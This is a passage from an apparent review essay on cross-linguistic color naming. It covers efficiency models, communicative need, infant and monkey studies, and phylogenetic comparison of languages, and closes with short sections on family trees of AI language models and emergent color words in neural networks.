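The model also accounts for several facts that were problems for the 1969 theory. Its optimal vocabularies have soft borders and often leave large regions of color space without a consistent name, much as Levinson found in Yélî Dnye. The model doesn't assume a list of eleven categories, but new categories appear in sudden steps as β increases, which resembles Berlin and Kay's sequence of stages. Existing categories also change gradually.

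### Very different vocabularies can be equally efficient

Real languages are much more efficient than their rotated versions, but the rotated versions may be a weak baseline. In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity* (2026), Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld point out that rotation moves categories along the hue columns of the chip chart, while the model measures distances in CIELAB. The chips form an irregular shape in CIELAB, so moving a category ten columns also changes its shape. Real languages might therefore be more efficient partly because rotation distorts the categories. For this reason, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld avoided rotation and made their inefficient vocabularies by shuffling the names of some of the colors.

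The distortion is probably not the whole explanation. Imel and Zaslavsky also measured how convex the categories were. A category is convex if every color between two of its members also belongs to it. Rotated vocabularies were still highly convex, and only 13% of real languages were more convex than all their rotated versions. Rotation evidently keeps most categories fairly convex but puts them in worse places.

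In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) tried a harder comparison. They made 800 artificial vocabularies with three to ten words each. They centered each word on a randomly chosen chip and made the word less likely to be used for chips farther from that center. They kept only vocabularies whose complexity was within the range of the survey's languages.

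All these random vocabularies were close to the optimal curve, and they tended to be more efficient than the real languages. 38% of them did not resemble any language in the survey, and this group was also more efficient than the real ones. Some of the difference may come from noise, since a real vocabulary is an average over speakers who disagree or make mistakes, while the artificial ones follow a formula. But even if real languages were slightly more efficient than they appear, the result would show that a vocabulary can be near the optimum without resembling a human one.

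Being near the optimum is also fairly easy. Convexity alone does not guarantee it. Imel and Zaslavsky showed this with 971,525 perfectly convex vocabularies, many of them very inefficient, but they found these using procedures designed to minimize accuracy. Carlsson and colleagues found another inefficient kind by dividing the chips by hue alone, so that a single word covered everything from the darkest chips to the lightest. In their random vocabularies, by contrast, each word covered a compact region of color space. Much of the efficiency of real languages may therefore come simply from using each word for a compact region, as many quite different vocabularies do.

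Regier, who helped develop both the 2007 model and the version based on the information bottleneck, also co-wrote the reply with Carlsson and colleagues. They say that these alternatives are no surprise, because the problem that the model solves can have several separate solutions that are best or nearly best. On their account, languages reach some of these solutions more easily than others because each generation learns its words from the one before and then uses them to communicate. They support this with simulated chains of neural networks. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had already found efficient vocabularies in networks that only communicated, but these vocabularies did not always resemble human ones.

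Languages with three color terms are a useful test of this reply, because the optimal three-term vocabulary differs clearly from those in the survey. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the real languages have a slightly worse solution that is easier to reach. Similarly, when Jraissati and Douven searched for the best three categories under the 2007 score, they often found black, white and a yellow-green, which scored almost the same as black, white and red. If red and yellow-green are almost equally efficient, efficiency cannot be the main reason why the third term is so often red.

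The reply is plausible, but it makes efficiency a smaller part of the explanation. Efficiency rules out many vocabularies, including those that pair opposite colors, and the way people learn and pass on words then has to select among the rest. For vocabularies with eleven terms, Jraissati and Douven likewise suspect that other causes take over, such as contact between communities, common ancestry and the surroundings. American English has eleven basic terms and is close to the optimum in Zaslavsky and colleagues' analysis, so the newer model does better here than the old score. However, the random vocabularies make closeness to the curve weaker evidence than it first seemed.

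### Where on the curve a language should lie

The model gives the best accuracy possible at each level of complexity but does not predict which level a language will have. Researchers fit β to each language's existing vocabulary. A language with two color words and one with thirty could both be perfectly efficient, so the theory alone does not predict that nearly all known languages have between two and about eleven basic terms.

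Real languages use only a small part of the curve. Carlsson and colleagues report complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits for the survey's languages. The upper figure is equivalent to about six equally common words with sharp borders. Giving every chip its own name could require as much as 8.4 bits. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, which reproduced the 2018 result, also found that languages cluster toward the simple end. It notes that researchers have tried to explain this by industrialization or communicative need, both of which are explanations from outside the model.

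This limits how much agreement the theory can explain. Two languages at the same point on the curve may have similar categories because both are efficient. But to explain why they are at the same point, we have to look at how much their speakers need to say about color, or how much complexity people are willing to learn.

### What the model takes for granted

The calculation starts from human perceptual distances, and different distances can reverse its results. In the four-color example, suppose an eye confuses opposite colors instead of neighboring ones, so that each meaning puts 1/2 on its own color and 1/2 on the opposite one. Pairing red with green would then provide one bit of information, and pairing red with yellow would provide none.

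Imel and Zaslavsky prove a similar result for a full circle of directions. If forward is treated as similar to backward, and left as similar to right, an optimal two-word vocabulary can group the opposites. They compare this to telling a friend either to go "straight", in whichever direction, or to "turn". Which concepts are efficient therefore depends on which things the learner treats as similar. In the color model, these similarities come from measurements of human vision, so the model's success does not show that a creature or machine with different sensors would form the same categories.

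The need distribution matters just as much. Imel and Zaslavsky also prove that for any vocabulary with convex categories, some need distribution makes it useless. If people only want to talk about shades of green, for example, a language with one word for green doesn't help them distinguish those shades, even if it has ten other color words. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld measured the effect of need in imaginary worlds with eleven meanings in a row. When all the meanings were equally common, the correlation between efficiency and convexity was 0.93. When 91% of the need fell on the two ends of the row, the correlation dropped to 0.29.

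For color, the original model inferred need from the color words themselves instead of measuring it independently. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*. For each language, they calculated the pattern of use that would make its vocabulary most informative, then averaged these patterns across all the languages. The method therefore assigns greater need to colors that are identified more precisely by their names. This is somewhat circular, because the inferred needs are the ones that best suit the vocabularies whose efficiency is being tested.

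Zaslavsky and colleagues partly answered this objection by estimating need from four fifths of the languages and testing the model on the rest. The shortfall of 0.18 bit was measured on the languages left out, so the model is not tailored to individual languages. But those languages share the general tendencies of the ones used to estimate need, so the test cannot show that the estimate reflects what people talk about.

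Zaslavsky and colleagues also tested whether perceptual distances alone would produce the same estimate of need. For each of 111 languages, they sorted 80 of the chips purely by their distance in CIELAB, into as many groups as the language had color terms. They then inferred need from these artificial vocabularies in the same way. The estimate from real languages was highest for a light and a dark color, while the estimate from the artificial vocabularies was higher for warm colors. Real color vocabularies therefore contain some pattern that the shape of color space does not predict. Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute it to communicative need, but shared history or habits of learning would also show up as need in this analysis if they had affected the vocabularies in the same way.

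If learners already see the same similarities and need to make the same distinctions, efficient communication can explain why they agree. To test whether people have the needs the model assumes, researchers have to measure those needs without using color words, for instance by recording the colors of the things people talk about.

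## Eyes, surroundings and use as sources of shared color categories

The efficiency models take two inputs, how similar colors look to people and how often people need to refer to each one. Similarity depends on human vision, while need depends on which colors people have around them and which of those are worth mentioning. If vision mostly determines the categories, any creature with eyes like ours should arrive at roughly the same ones. If need matters as much, the creature would also have to have somewhat similar surroundings and reasons to mention colors.

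### Simulated people with human vision

Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, gave simulated people one property of the human eye and no other knowledge of human life. This property was the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in hue a person can detect, which varies across the spectrum. Each simulated person, or agent, perceived a color as a single number between 0 and 1 and started with no color words.

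The agents developed words by playing a game in pairs. Both players saw two colors that differed by at least the just-noticeable difference. If both colors fell in the same category for the speaker, the speaker split that category and invented a new word for each part. The speaker then named one of the colors, and the hearer guessed which one. Both players dropped their other words for that category if the guess was correct, and the hearer learned the speaker's word if it was wrong. Over thousands of games, some words spread to neighboring categories and merged them, until the population shared 10 to 20 color words.

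Baronchelli and colleagues grouped 50 isolated populations, each with 50 agents, into a "world" and calculated D, Kay and Regier's measure of how far apart the color words of different languages lie. In some worlds, the agents' just-noticeable difference varied with hue as it does in humans. In "neutral" worlds, it was the human average for every hue. D was about 1.14 times as high in the neutral worlds. Randomly rotating the real languages of the World Color Survey raises D by the same factor.

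The populations had no common history and no special need for any color, so the uneven threshold must have caused the extra agreement. This shows that vision could produce a regularity as strong as the survey's, but not that it did. The match concerns how tightly the words cluster, not where they cluster, so a set of languages that all had a word for turquoise might also have passed the test. The agents also saw only hue, so they could not develop words for black, white or brown.

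Even this simulation does not fully separate the eye from its surroundings. Baronchelli and colleagues based their human threshold on research by Long, Yang and Purves (2006) into how the light in natural scenes predicts the colors people see. If human vision has adapted to natural scenes, agents with human vision have inherited some information about those scenes. In *Colour vision is aligned with natural scene statistics*, Skelton, Franklin and Bosten (2023) tested infants at four months and reported that the fit between human vision and natural scenes appears early in life.

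### Warm and cool colors

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, looked for the influence of need by asking how precisely people can communicate each color. Their measure, surprisal, is the amount of information a listener still lacks about a chip after hearing its name:

S(c) = Σ (all words w) P(w|c) × log₂ [1 / P(c|w)]

Here P(w|c) is the share of speakers who use word w for chip c, and P(c|w) is the probability that a listener should assign to c after hearing w. If everyone uses one word for the same four equally likely chips, each chip has a surprisal of 2 bits. If the word covers 16 equally likely chips, each has a surprisal of 4 bits, which means communication is less precise.

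Gibson and colleagues applied this to 80 chips in the survey's 110 languages. They also collected data from speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane', the language of about 6,000 people who farm, hunt and forage in the Bolivian lowlands. In every language, warm colors such as red, orange and yellow had lower surprisal than blues and greens.

Gibson and colleagues analyzed 20,000 photographs in which observers had marked the main object. The objects tended to be warm-colored and the backgrounds cool. The more a color appeared in objects rather than backgrounds, the lower its surprisal, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.57 in the three languages they studied themselves. They propose that languages develop more precise names for the colors of objects because people talk about objects more than backgrounds.

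The photographs are an imperfect sample of what people see. Microsoft had picked them from a larger collection because they showed a salient object, and they don't represent what someone in a Tsimane' village sees in a day. However, Gibson and colleagues found a similar pattern in measurements of fruit that primates eat. They also concede that cause and effect could run the other way, with primate vision shaping the surroundings. Fruit may have evolved warm colors because these catch the attention of primates, which then spread the seeds.

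Zaslavsky and colleagues objected more directly that the artificial vocabularies they had built from CIELAB distances alone were also more precise for warm colors. When the researchers weighted each color by how often it appeared in the photographed objects, surprisal in the artificial vocabularies correlated with surprisal in the real ones at 0.73. The colors common in objects also tend to lie far from gray, so they may simply be the ones that stand out. We would therefore expect the warm–cool pattern from vision alone, which makes it poor evidence for need.

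Zaslavsky and colleagues found better evidence for the role of need in the same photographs. If a vocabulary suits its speakers' needs, surprisal should fall steadily as need rises. The survey's vocabularies showed this relation clearly when need was estimated from the photographs (a correlation of 0.83), but only weakly when it was estimated from the artificial vocabularies (0.32). The formula builds in some of this relation by having the listener expect common colors more, but it does so for both estimates. Because the photographs contain no color words, using them also avoids the circularity of inferring need from the vocabularies being tested.

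The division into warm and cool colors does not follow directly from how the eye encodes color, either. The eye and the first relays to the brain compare signals from the three kinds of cone cell in two channels. *Warm versus cool colors and their relation to color perception* reports that the division does not match these channels or the red–green and blue–yellow axes of color appearance.

### Inferring need from the best examples

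Photographs give a single estimate of need for the whole world. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) wanted a separate estimate for each of 130 languages, which they could test on data they had not used to make it. They started with the chip that speakers choose as the best example of each word. They assumed that this chip is the average of all the colors people use the word for, weighted by how often they mention each color.

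Suppose a word covers three shades in a row, each 10 units from the next. If speakers needed all three equally often, the average shade, weighted by need, would be the middle one. If the word's best example lies 4.3 units from the middle shade toward the third, speakers presumably need the third shade more often. Many patterns of need would put the average there. Twomey and colleagues' algorithm picks the most even one, which here is a ratio of 1:2:4 across the three shades.

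Averaged over the 130 languages, the inferred need for some colors was up to 36 times that for others. It was high for bright yellows and reds and low for blue-green pastels. But it was also low for browns, which Gibson and colleagues had counted among the warm colors, so need does not decrease steadily from warm to cool colors.

Twomey and colleagues then used each language's inferred needs to predict how its speakers would name all 330 chips. The survey had run this naming task separately from the choice of best examples. For 84% of the 110 languages tested, the predictions were significantly better than ones that assumed equal need for every color. Predictions also improved for some languages that had looked like exceptions, including Karajá, which has a single word for yellow, green and blue.

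Inferring need from best examples is less circular than inferring it from the names themselves, but the best examples are not fully independent of the names. The same people chose the best examples and named the chips, and best examples are strong clues to where a category lies. Regier and colleagues had predicted most of Berinmo's color names from its best examples without considering need. Some improvement was therefore likely however people had chosen the best examples. If people choose a certain red because it looks especially pure or vivid, the algorithm will count their choice as need. Twomey and colleagues checked for vividness and found only a weak correlation with average need (0.13).

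Comparisons with real objects provide a better test. Twomey and colleagues measured the colors of 26 species of fruit from a Ugandan forest, all eaten by primates with color vision like ours. Inferred need was high for the colors of ripe fruit and low for those of unripe fruit. They suggest that people everywhere talk about the kinds of things that stand out to eyes like ours, not that languages developed color words for naming fruit. Inferred need also correlated with the colors of the photographed objects, but only at 0.3, even after they left out the lightest and darkest chips.

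### Needs that differ between communities

If need shapes color vocabularies, communities with different needs should have different vocabularies. Gibson and colleagues compared speakers of three languages on the average surprisal of the 80 chips and on how much speakers disagreed when recalling the color of familiar things such as bananas, blood and the sky.

| Speakers | Average surprisal (bits) | Disagreement about familiar things (bits) |
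|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 4.88 | 1.06 |
| Bolivian Spanish | 3.86 | 0.30 |
| English | 3.80 | 0.33 |

A typical Tsimane' color word leaves a listener about as unsure which color chip is meant as if there were 29 equally likely chips, compared with 14 for an English word. Gibson and colleagues suspected that the Tsimane' have less use for color words. To test this, they showed people two objects that differed only in color, one after the other, and asked what each was. English speakers mentioned color far more often than the Tsimane' did. The Tsimane' were more likely to mention color for manufactured things, such as cups and combs, than for fruit and vegetables.

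Manufactured goods plausibly increase the need for color words, because two cups may differ only in color, while a green banana also differs from a yellow one in firmness and taste. But the Tsimane' who had more contact with Spanish also used more color terms. Manufactured goods and Spanish words probably reach villages through the same contacts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in color vocabulary comes from need and how much from borrowing.

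Twomey and colleagues found that color needs vary widely across languages. A typical language's inferred needs were nearly as far from the world average (9.9 units) as that average was from equal need for all colors (11.2 units). Waorani, spoken in Ecuador, had unusually high need for white and medium blues, and Martu-Wangka, spoken in Australia, for pinks and medium reds. These estimates are rough because the researchers inferred the need for 330 color chips from only a handful of best examples per language.

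Some of the variation follows geography. The inferred needs of two languages were 8.4% more similar if their speakers lived in the same ecological region, and 2.9% less similar for every tenfold increase in the distance between them. Sharing a language family had no significant effect. Trade and borrowing could explain the effect of distance, but the effect of ecological region held after accounting for distance, so it is better evidence that surroundings matter. Both effects are small, and Twomey and colleagues describe most of the differences between languages as idiosyncratic. Researchers can set the need directly only in simulations, as Chaabouni and colleagues did by controlling how finely their neural networks had to distinguish colors.

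### Infants and monkeys

Infants and monkeys see color much as adults do but have no color words. So if vision alone creates color categories, both should have them.

Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested infants aged four to six months. Because infants tend to look longer at something new, the researchers repeatedly showed them two squares of one color, then changed the color of one square. Infants who looked longer at the changed square had treated its color as new, while those who didn't had treated the two colors as the same kind of thing. The experiment used 14 colors and included 179 infants, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*.

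The infants divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These categories were organized around hues that are often central to color words in the survey's languages, and their boundaries roughly matched the two channels in which the visual system first compares cone signals. Brain activity also provides similar evidence. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) found that some brain areas in five- to seven-month-old infants responded more when a display alternated between green and blue than when it alternated between two greens, although both pairs were equally far apart in CIELAB.

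The infants distinguished green from blue, but most of the survey's languages use one word for both, so people can apparently start life with a color distinction that they never name.

In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested macaques, which have nearly the same cone cells and visual brain areas as humans. A monkey saw a colored disc, waited less than a second, and then saw four discs. It earned a drink if it looked at the one that exactly matched the first. The colors came from 64 hues evenly spaced around a circle in CIELUV, a color space related to CIELAB. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

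Garside and colleagues examined the monkeys' mistakes for signs of color categories. Someone with a category for orange tends to remember a reddish orange as a more typical orange than it was, so wrong choices should drift toward the center of the category. On average, the monkeys' mistakes drifted toward two colors, a peach and a teal, as though the animals shared two categories.

An uneven color space would produce the same drift. If the 64 hues are more alike around teal than their spacing suggests, monkeys will often confuse the hues there, even if they have no category for teal. The two explanations predict different patterns of mistakes. With a category, monkeys would mistake a color at the edge for one nearer the center more often than the reverse, while in an uneven space they would mistake two neighboring colors for each other equally often.

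The uneven space fitted the monkeys' shared mistakes better than categories did. When Garside and colleagues analyzed data from people in the same way, they found signs of both an uneven space and categories, and the model with categories fitted better. One of the four monkeys made one-sided mistakes around a pea green, so monkeys can evidently form a color category without language, and the test can detect one. But the other three did not share this category, and the four had no others in common.

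The test was limited because all the hues had the same lightness and saturation. Such a set contains no good example of red or yellow, two of the colors on which the world's languages agree most. People still showed shared categories on sets like this, so the contrast with monkeys stands, but the monkeys might have done better with a vivid red.

### Why the two results disagree

Before they learn words, infants seem to have color categories close to those of many languages, while adult monkeys with nearly the same eyes have none in common. Garside and colleagues point out that infants of several months have already had a good deal of exposure to culture, including toys and clothes in bright, standard colors and adults talking about them, so the infants' agreement could partly be an artifact of shared training. This possibility is hard to rule out because newborns can't easily do the test.

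The human brain may also organize color in a way that the macaque brain does not, even though human and macaque eyes are alike. And the two experiments measured different things. Looking times show which pairs of hues an infant treats as different, but it is hard to tell from them whether the infant has a true category or the kind of uneven color space that explained the monkeys' apparent categories. Infants might look longer at a change from green to blue because it is a bigger change to them than its distance in CIELAB implies.

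In both monkeys and adult humans, mistakes drifted away from the colors at the two ends of the early channel that depends on short-wavelength cones. The infants' boundaries also lined up with the early channels. The eye probably makes boundaries easier to draw in some parts of color space than in others. Something else also seems to affect whether anyone draws a boundary there and whether others draw the same one. Garside and colleagues suggest it is language, which would let people settle on the distinctions that are useful to them.

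Evidence from other animals is inconclusive. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes a classic experiment in which pigeons switched from one color match to another at nearly the same hues, even after researchers changed the training colors. This suggests fixed categories, but an uneven color space might also explain it.

### What a learner with other sensors would share

Color universals therefore hold only among creatures with a certain kind of eye and a certain way of life. Baronchelli's neutral agents lacked that kind of eye. Each population had a workable color vocabulary, but different populations agreed no more than the randomly rotated languages do.

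Things that look alike to people may look different to a machine with different sensors. For example, a leaf usually reflects far more near-infrared light than a wall painted the same green. Human eyes cannot detect this light, but to an infrared camera the two could look as different as black and white. Researchers can predict some of these differences. *In the eye of the beholder* modeled how wild fruits would appear to a mammal with two kinds of cone and a bird with four, using measurements of the light the fruits reflect.

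We should expect such a learner to share a distinction with us if its sensors can register the difference and its task depends on it. A fruit-picking robot and a monkey both need to separate ripe fruit from unripe. If the robot detects ripeness from infrared light, the two might agree about nearly every fruit in an orchard but disagree about a red plastic apple. We have much less reason to expect the learner to have a category for red, divide the spectrum into as many parts as English does, or put the boundaries in the same places.

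Most machines that learn about color use images from cameras that people designed to suit human eyes, and people chose what to photograph. If such a machine agrees with us about color, human vision and human interests may both have contributed to that agreement.

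## Word meanings in related languages: agreement through shared history

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented data on marriage customs in 350 cultures and argued that societies tend to develop through the same stages. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some of these cultures might have inherited their customs from a common ancestor or borrowed them from neighbors. Tylor might therefore have counted one invention many times. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

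Languages raise the same problem. If Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all make a distinction that Latin already made, they provide one observation of it, not three. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, give three reasons why a feature may be common: languages tend to change toward it, a language that had it left unusually many descendants, or the earliest languages had it by chance and passed it on. Only the first reason calls for an explanation in terms of human minds or the world.

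### Balanced samples and family trees

One remedy is a balanced sample, which avoids including languages that are closely related or whose speakers live near each other. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes an early sample of 50 languages, with at most one from each major grouping and each cultural area. The sample still included Maasai and Songhai, two African languages that may be distant relatives. Balanced samples also discard most of the available data, sometimes leaving too little for statistical tests.

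The other remedy keeps all the languages and includes their family tree in the calculation. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that although two related species are not independent observations, any difference between them must have arisen after they split, independently of changes elsewhere in the tree. The same is true of languages, so researchers can test whether two features are connected by checking whether they tend to change together on many separate branches.

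Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much shared history can matter. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds (a correlation of 0.39). But along the branches of the family tree, changes in the number of speakers had almost no correlation with changes in the number of sounds (−0.04). The overall correlation comes from differences between whole families, which Jäger attributes to geography and accidents of history.

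Languages that put grammatical markers at the start of a word tend to have prepositions, while those that put them at the end tend to have postpositions, which follow the noun. In the same test, these features did change together along the branches (0.35).

In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed universals of grammar while controlling for descent and geography. They report statistical support for about a third. Some of the others may still be true, but the number of languages that fit them is not enough to show it.

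### Color terms in an Australian language family

Bowern and Hannah Haynie applied the family-tree method to color terms in 189 Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia (Bowern 2016, *How colors get their names*). These languages descend from a single language spoken about 6,000 years ago, but their color vocabularies vary widely. Darkinyung has two color terms and Kaytetye has at least eight.

Haynie and Bowern combined the family tree with a list of the color terms in each language. Their model included the rates at which languages gain and lose terms. They used a computer to adjust the model millions of times to fit the data, then used a sample of the results to estimate which terms the ancestral languages had.

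The reconstructions consistently included words for black, white and red, and in many parts of the tree they consistently lacked a word for blue. The presence of words for yellow and green was less certain. The results mostly supported Berlin and Kay's order but suggested that languages had lost color terms, which Berlin and Kay had not expected.

A family tree lets researchers count changes instead of languages. If several branches separately gain a word for yellow or green after they already have one for red, each gain is further evidence that the word for red tends to come first. But if the common ancestor already had a word for red, researchers can learn little from its descendants about how languages first acquire one.

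Nash, in *Loss of color terms not demonstrated*, objected that the vocabularies were incomplete and that the method treated every missing word as absent from the language. If nobody had written down a language's word for yellow, the model could count this as a loss. In *Reply to Nash*, Bowern and Haynie (2017) maintain that, even with the missing data, the evidence shows that languages lost color terms. Gaps could also distort the evidence for the order in which color terms appear, since a short word list is probably more likely to include black than blue.

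The language families a study includes also affect how common a color term appears to be. *Ultraviolet light affects the color vocabulary* reports that about 19% of the Pama-Nyungan languages in its data have a dedicated word for blue, while all the languages in the Uralic family, which includes Finnish and Hungarian, have one. Shared ancestry seems to affect which languages have the word in at least the Austronesian and Indo-European families, although the results depend on the family tree and method used.

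### Comparing 1,010 meanings

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from ten families. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that a simple neural network learns from the contexts in which words occur. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Each language's vectors came from a separate network trained on that language's Wikipedia.

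To compare "beautiful" with its French translation, *beau*, Thompson and colleagues found the 100 English words on their list that were closest to "beautiful". They then translated these neighbors into French and correlated the neighbors' similarity to "beautiful" with the translations' similarity to *beau*. They repeated this starting from French and averaged the two correlations to get the alignment.

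The three closest neighbors of "beautiful" are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations have similarities to *beau* of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. With only these three neighbors, the correlation between the English and French similarities would be 0.16. A correlation depends only on whether the same words are relatively close in both languages, so the smaller French similarities overall don't lower it.

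Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. Words for natural things, artifacts and actions generally aligned less well. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "move" 0.14, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. Even two sets of English vectors learned from different texts had an average alignment of 0.53, so 0.37 is fairly high on this scale.

"Week" aligns better across languages than "feather", which we would not expect if words simply named divisions that exist in nature. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned words belong to systems with a tight internal structure. In any language that counts in tens, for example, "five" has the same relation to "ten". Irregular Danish number words, such as the word for 60, which comes from "three twenties", aligned slightly less well with other languages than regular Danish ones did. Counting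 in tens and the seven-day week are human inventions, so high agreement can come from a system that many societies adopted.

Thompson and colleagues found that languages aligned better when their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 traits unrelated to language. More closely related languages also aligned better, although the researchers could test this only within the Indo-European family. Culture, geography and descent together accounted for about 36% of the variation in alignment. Cultural similarity still predicted alignment after the researchers controlled for distance and descent. Among the topics compared, the link with culture was strongest for words about food and drink.

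### What the text models can show

Thompson and colleagues in effect compared neural networks that had the same design and objective but were trained on different data. The low scores for many words show that design and objective alone were not enough to make the networks agree.

The scores are an imperfect measure of what words mean to people. They correlated at only 0.33 with human similarity ratings for 201 pairs of Dutch and English words. Wikipedia's editors also translate articles from other languages, which could make word meanings look more alike. The main findings held when Thompson and colleagues used film subtitles instead, but many subtitles are translations too.

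Random errors would not make languages from similar cultures align better, so noise cannot explain the whole pattern. But people in similar cultures may also write about similar topics. If one society uses feathers mainly in hats and another in pillows, the word for "feather" will appear in different contexts, even if both agree on what a feather is.

*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) also used models trained on Wikipedia in 35 languages, and again found that meanings vary with geographical and cultural distance. It reports that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship with concreteness. The effect of culture and distance is therefore better supported than the claim that concreteness makes no difference.

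### Emotion words

Researchers can also compare meanings by looking at colexification, the use of one word for several concepts. The Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one word for both grief and anxiety. Speakers of the two languages may therefore think of grief somewhat differently.

Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, used this method to compare 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they built a network linking concepts expressed by the same word and divided it into clusters. They then compared the families' clusters on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

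The average score was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colors. Networks with few links can produce misleadingly low scores, but the gap remained when Jackson and colleagues kept only clusters that matched better than chance (0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colors). Color is therefore a relatively favorable case for universals, and we shouldn't assume that languages agree as well on other concepts.

Language families that were geographically farther apart had less similar emotion clusters (a correlation of −0.26). Known common ancestors within each family cannot explain this pattern, because the analysis compared whole families. Contact between neighbors could explain it, and so could older common ancestors that linguists have not identified. Thompson and colleagues found only a weak link with distance when they applied a similar method to a wider range of words, so the influence of geography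 may depend on which concepts are compared.

Jackson and colleagues also found a common structure, in which languages mainly separate emotions by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. Pleasantness best predicted the clusters in 13 of the 19 language families they could analyze, and arousal did in the other six. There were exceptions, such as Austronesian languages with one word for both pity and love. Jackson and colleagues link the common structure to human physiology. A learner without a similar body might therefore not develop it from its own experience, but could still pick it up from human text.

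### Descent among AI models

AI models can inherit concepts more directly than languages do. Developers often start with an existing model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and train them further. They also train models on text generated by other models, which resembles borrowing between languages. Even models without these connections may have similar architectures and learn from many of the same web pages.

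In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) used a method from genetics to build family trees of 111 open language models and 45 closed ones. They treated a piece of unfinished text like a gene and its possible continuations like variants of that gene. In the setup they recommend, each model continues 128 passages of mathematics or code 32 times, and the method compares only the first four characters of each continuation.

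The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

Here P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g) are how often the two models give continuation a for passage g, and each sum covers all passages and continuations. S is 1 if both models give each continuation at the same rate for every passage, and 0 if they never give the same continuation for the same passage. For example, if there is only one passage, and one model always continues it with "x" while the other writes "x" half the time and "y" half the time, S is 0.71.

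The method mostly grouped models into their known families, such as Llama and Mistral. In a test with five related Mistral models, it also recovered the true branching pattern. *LLM DNA* (2025) presents another tree based on how models behave, which generally follows known lines of descent, such as from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

However, similar behavior does not prove common descent. Linguists can infer that English "name" and Hindi *nām* are related partly because the link between sound and meaning is mostly arbitrary, so many such resemblances are unlikely to arise independently. But two unrelated models may continue a calculation the same way simply because that way is correct. The tree in *LLM DNA* roughly follows the years from 2023 to 2025, which could reflect increasing ability as well as ancestry. A tree also gives each model only one parent, while a real model can inherit one model's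 weights and learn from another's output.

### How many independent models there are

Statisticians can express the effect of such relationships as an effective sample size. If n independent measurements each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average is

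effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty models with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 therefore count as only about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models barely raises that number, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between models | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
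| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula assumes that we are estimating an average and that all measurements have the same variance and all pairs the same correlation. When correlations differ, their average can replace r. Suppose 20 models belong to four families of five, with correlations of 0.9 within families and 0.2 between them. Together they count as 2.6 independent models, only slightly more than the 2.5 we would get from one model per family.

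The formula corrects for descent only if r includes just the similarity that comes from shared history. Two models may also give similar answers because both are right, and counting that similarity as descent would assume that shared history explains it, which is the question at issue. Correlated errors are a better guide to shared history, although part of the correlation may have other causes, as with the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

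A balanced sample of models, with one from each family, has the same weakness as a balanced sample of languages. Macklin-Cordes and Round mention that the whole world may in effect be one linguistic area, where some features are common only because they spread very long ago. The comparison is even closer for large language models, because most of them learn from much of the same web text.

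## Artificial agents and language models that develop color words

Language models learn about color from people who already have words for it. Networks that have never seen human language cannot have copied our vocabulary, so several research groups have given such networks colors to communicate about and studied the words they develop.

### A guessing game for two networks

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of networks, a speaker and a listener, to play a game with the survey's 330 chips, represented as CIELAB coordinates. The speaker received a target chip and sent one of 1,024 initially meaningless words. The listener received the word and two chips, and had to pick the target. The only training signal was whether the listener chose correctly, so the objective did not favor a small vocabulary, and the speaker had enough words to name every chip separately.

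Some games required finer distinctions than others. In the hardest, the two chips could be closer together than 80% of all pairs, and in the easiest, they could be closer than only 20%. The researchers ran each setting from 20 random starts and kept the runs in which the listener was right at least 95% of the time, which left 60 vocabularies.

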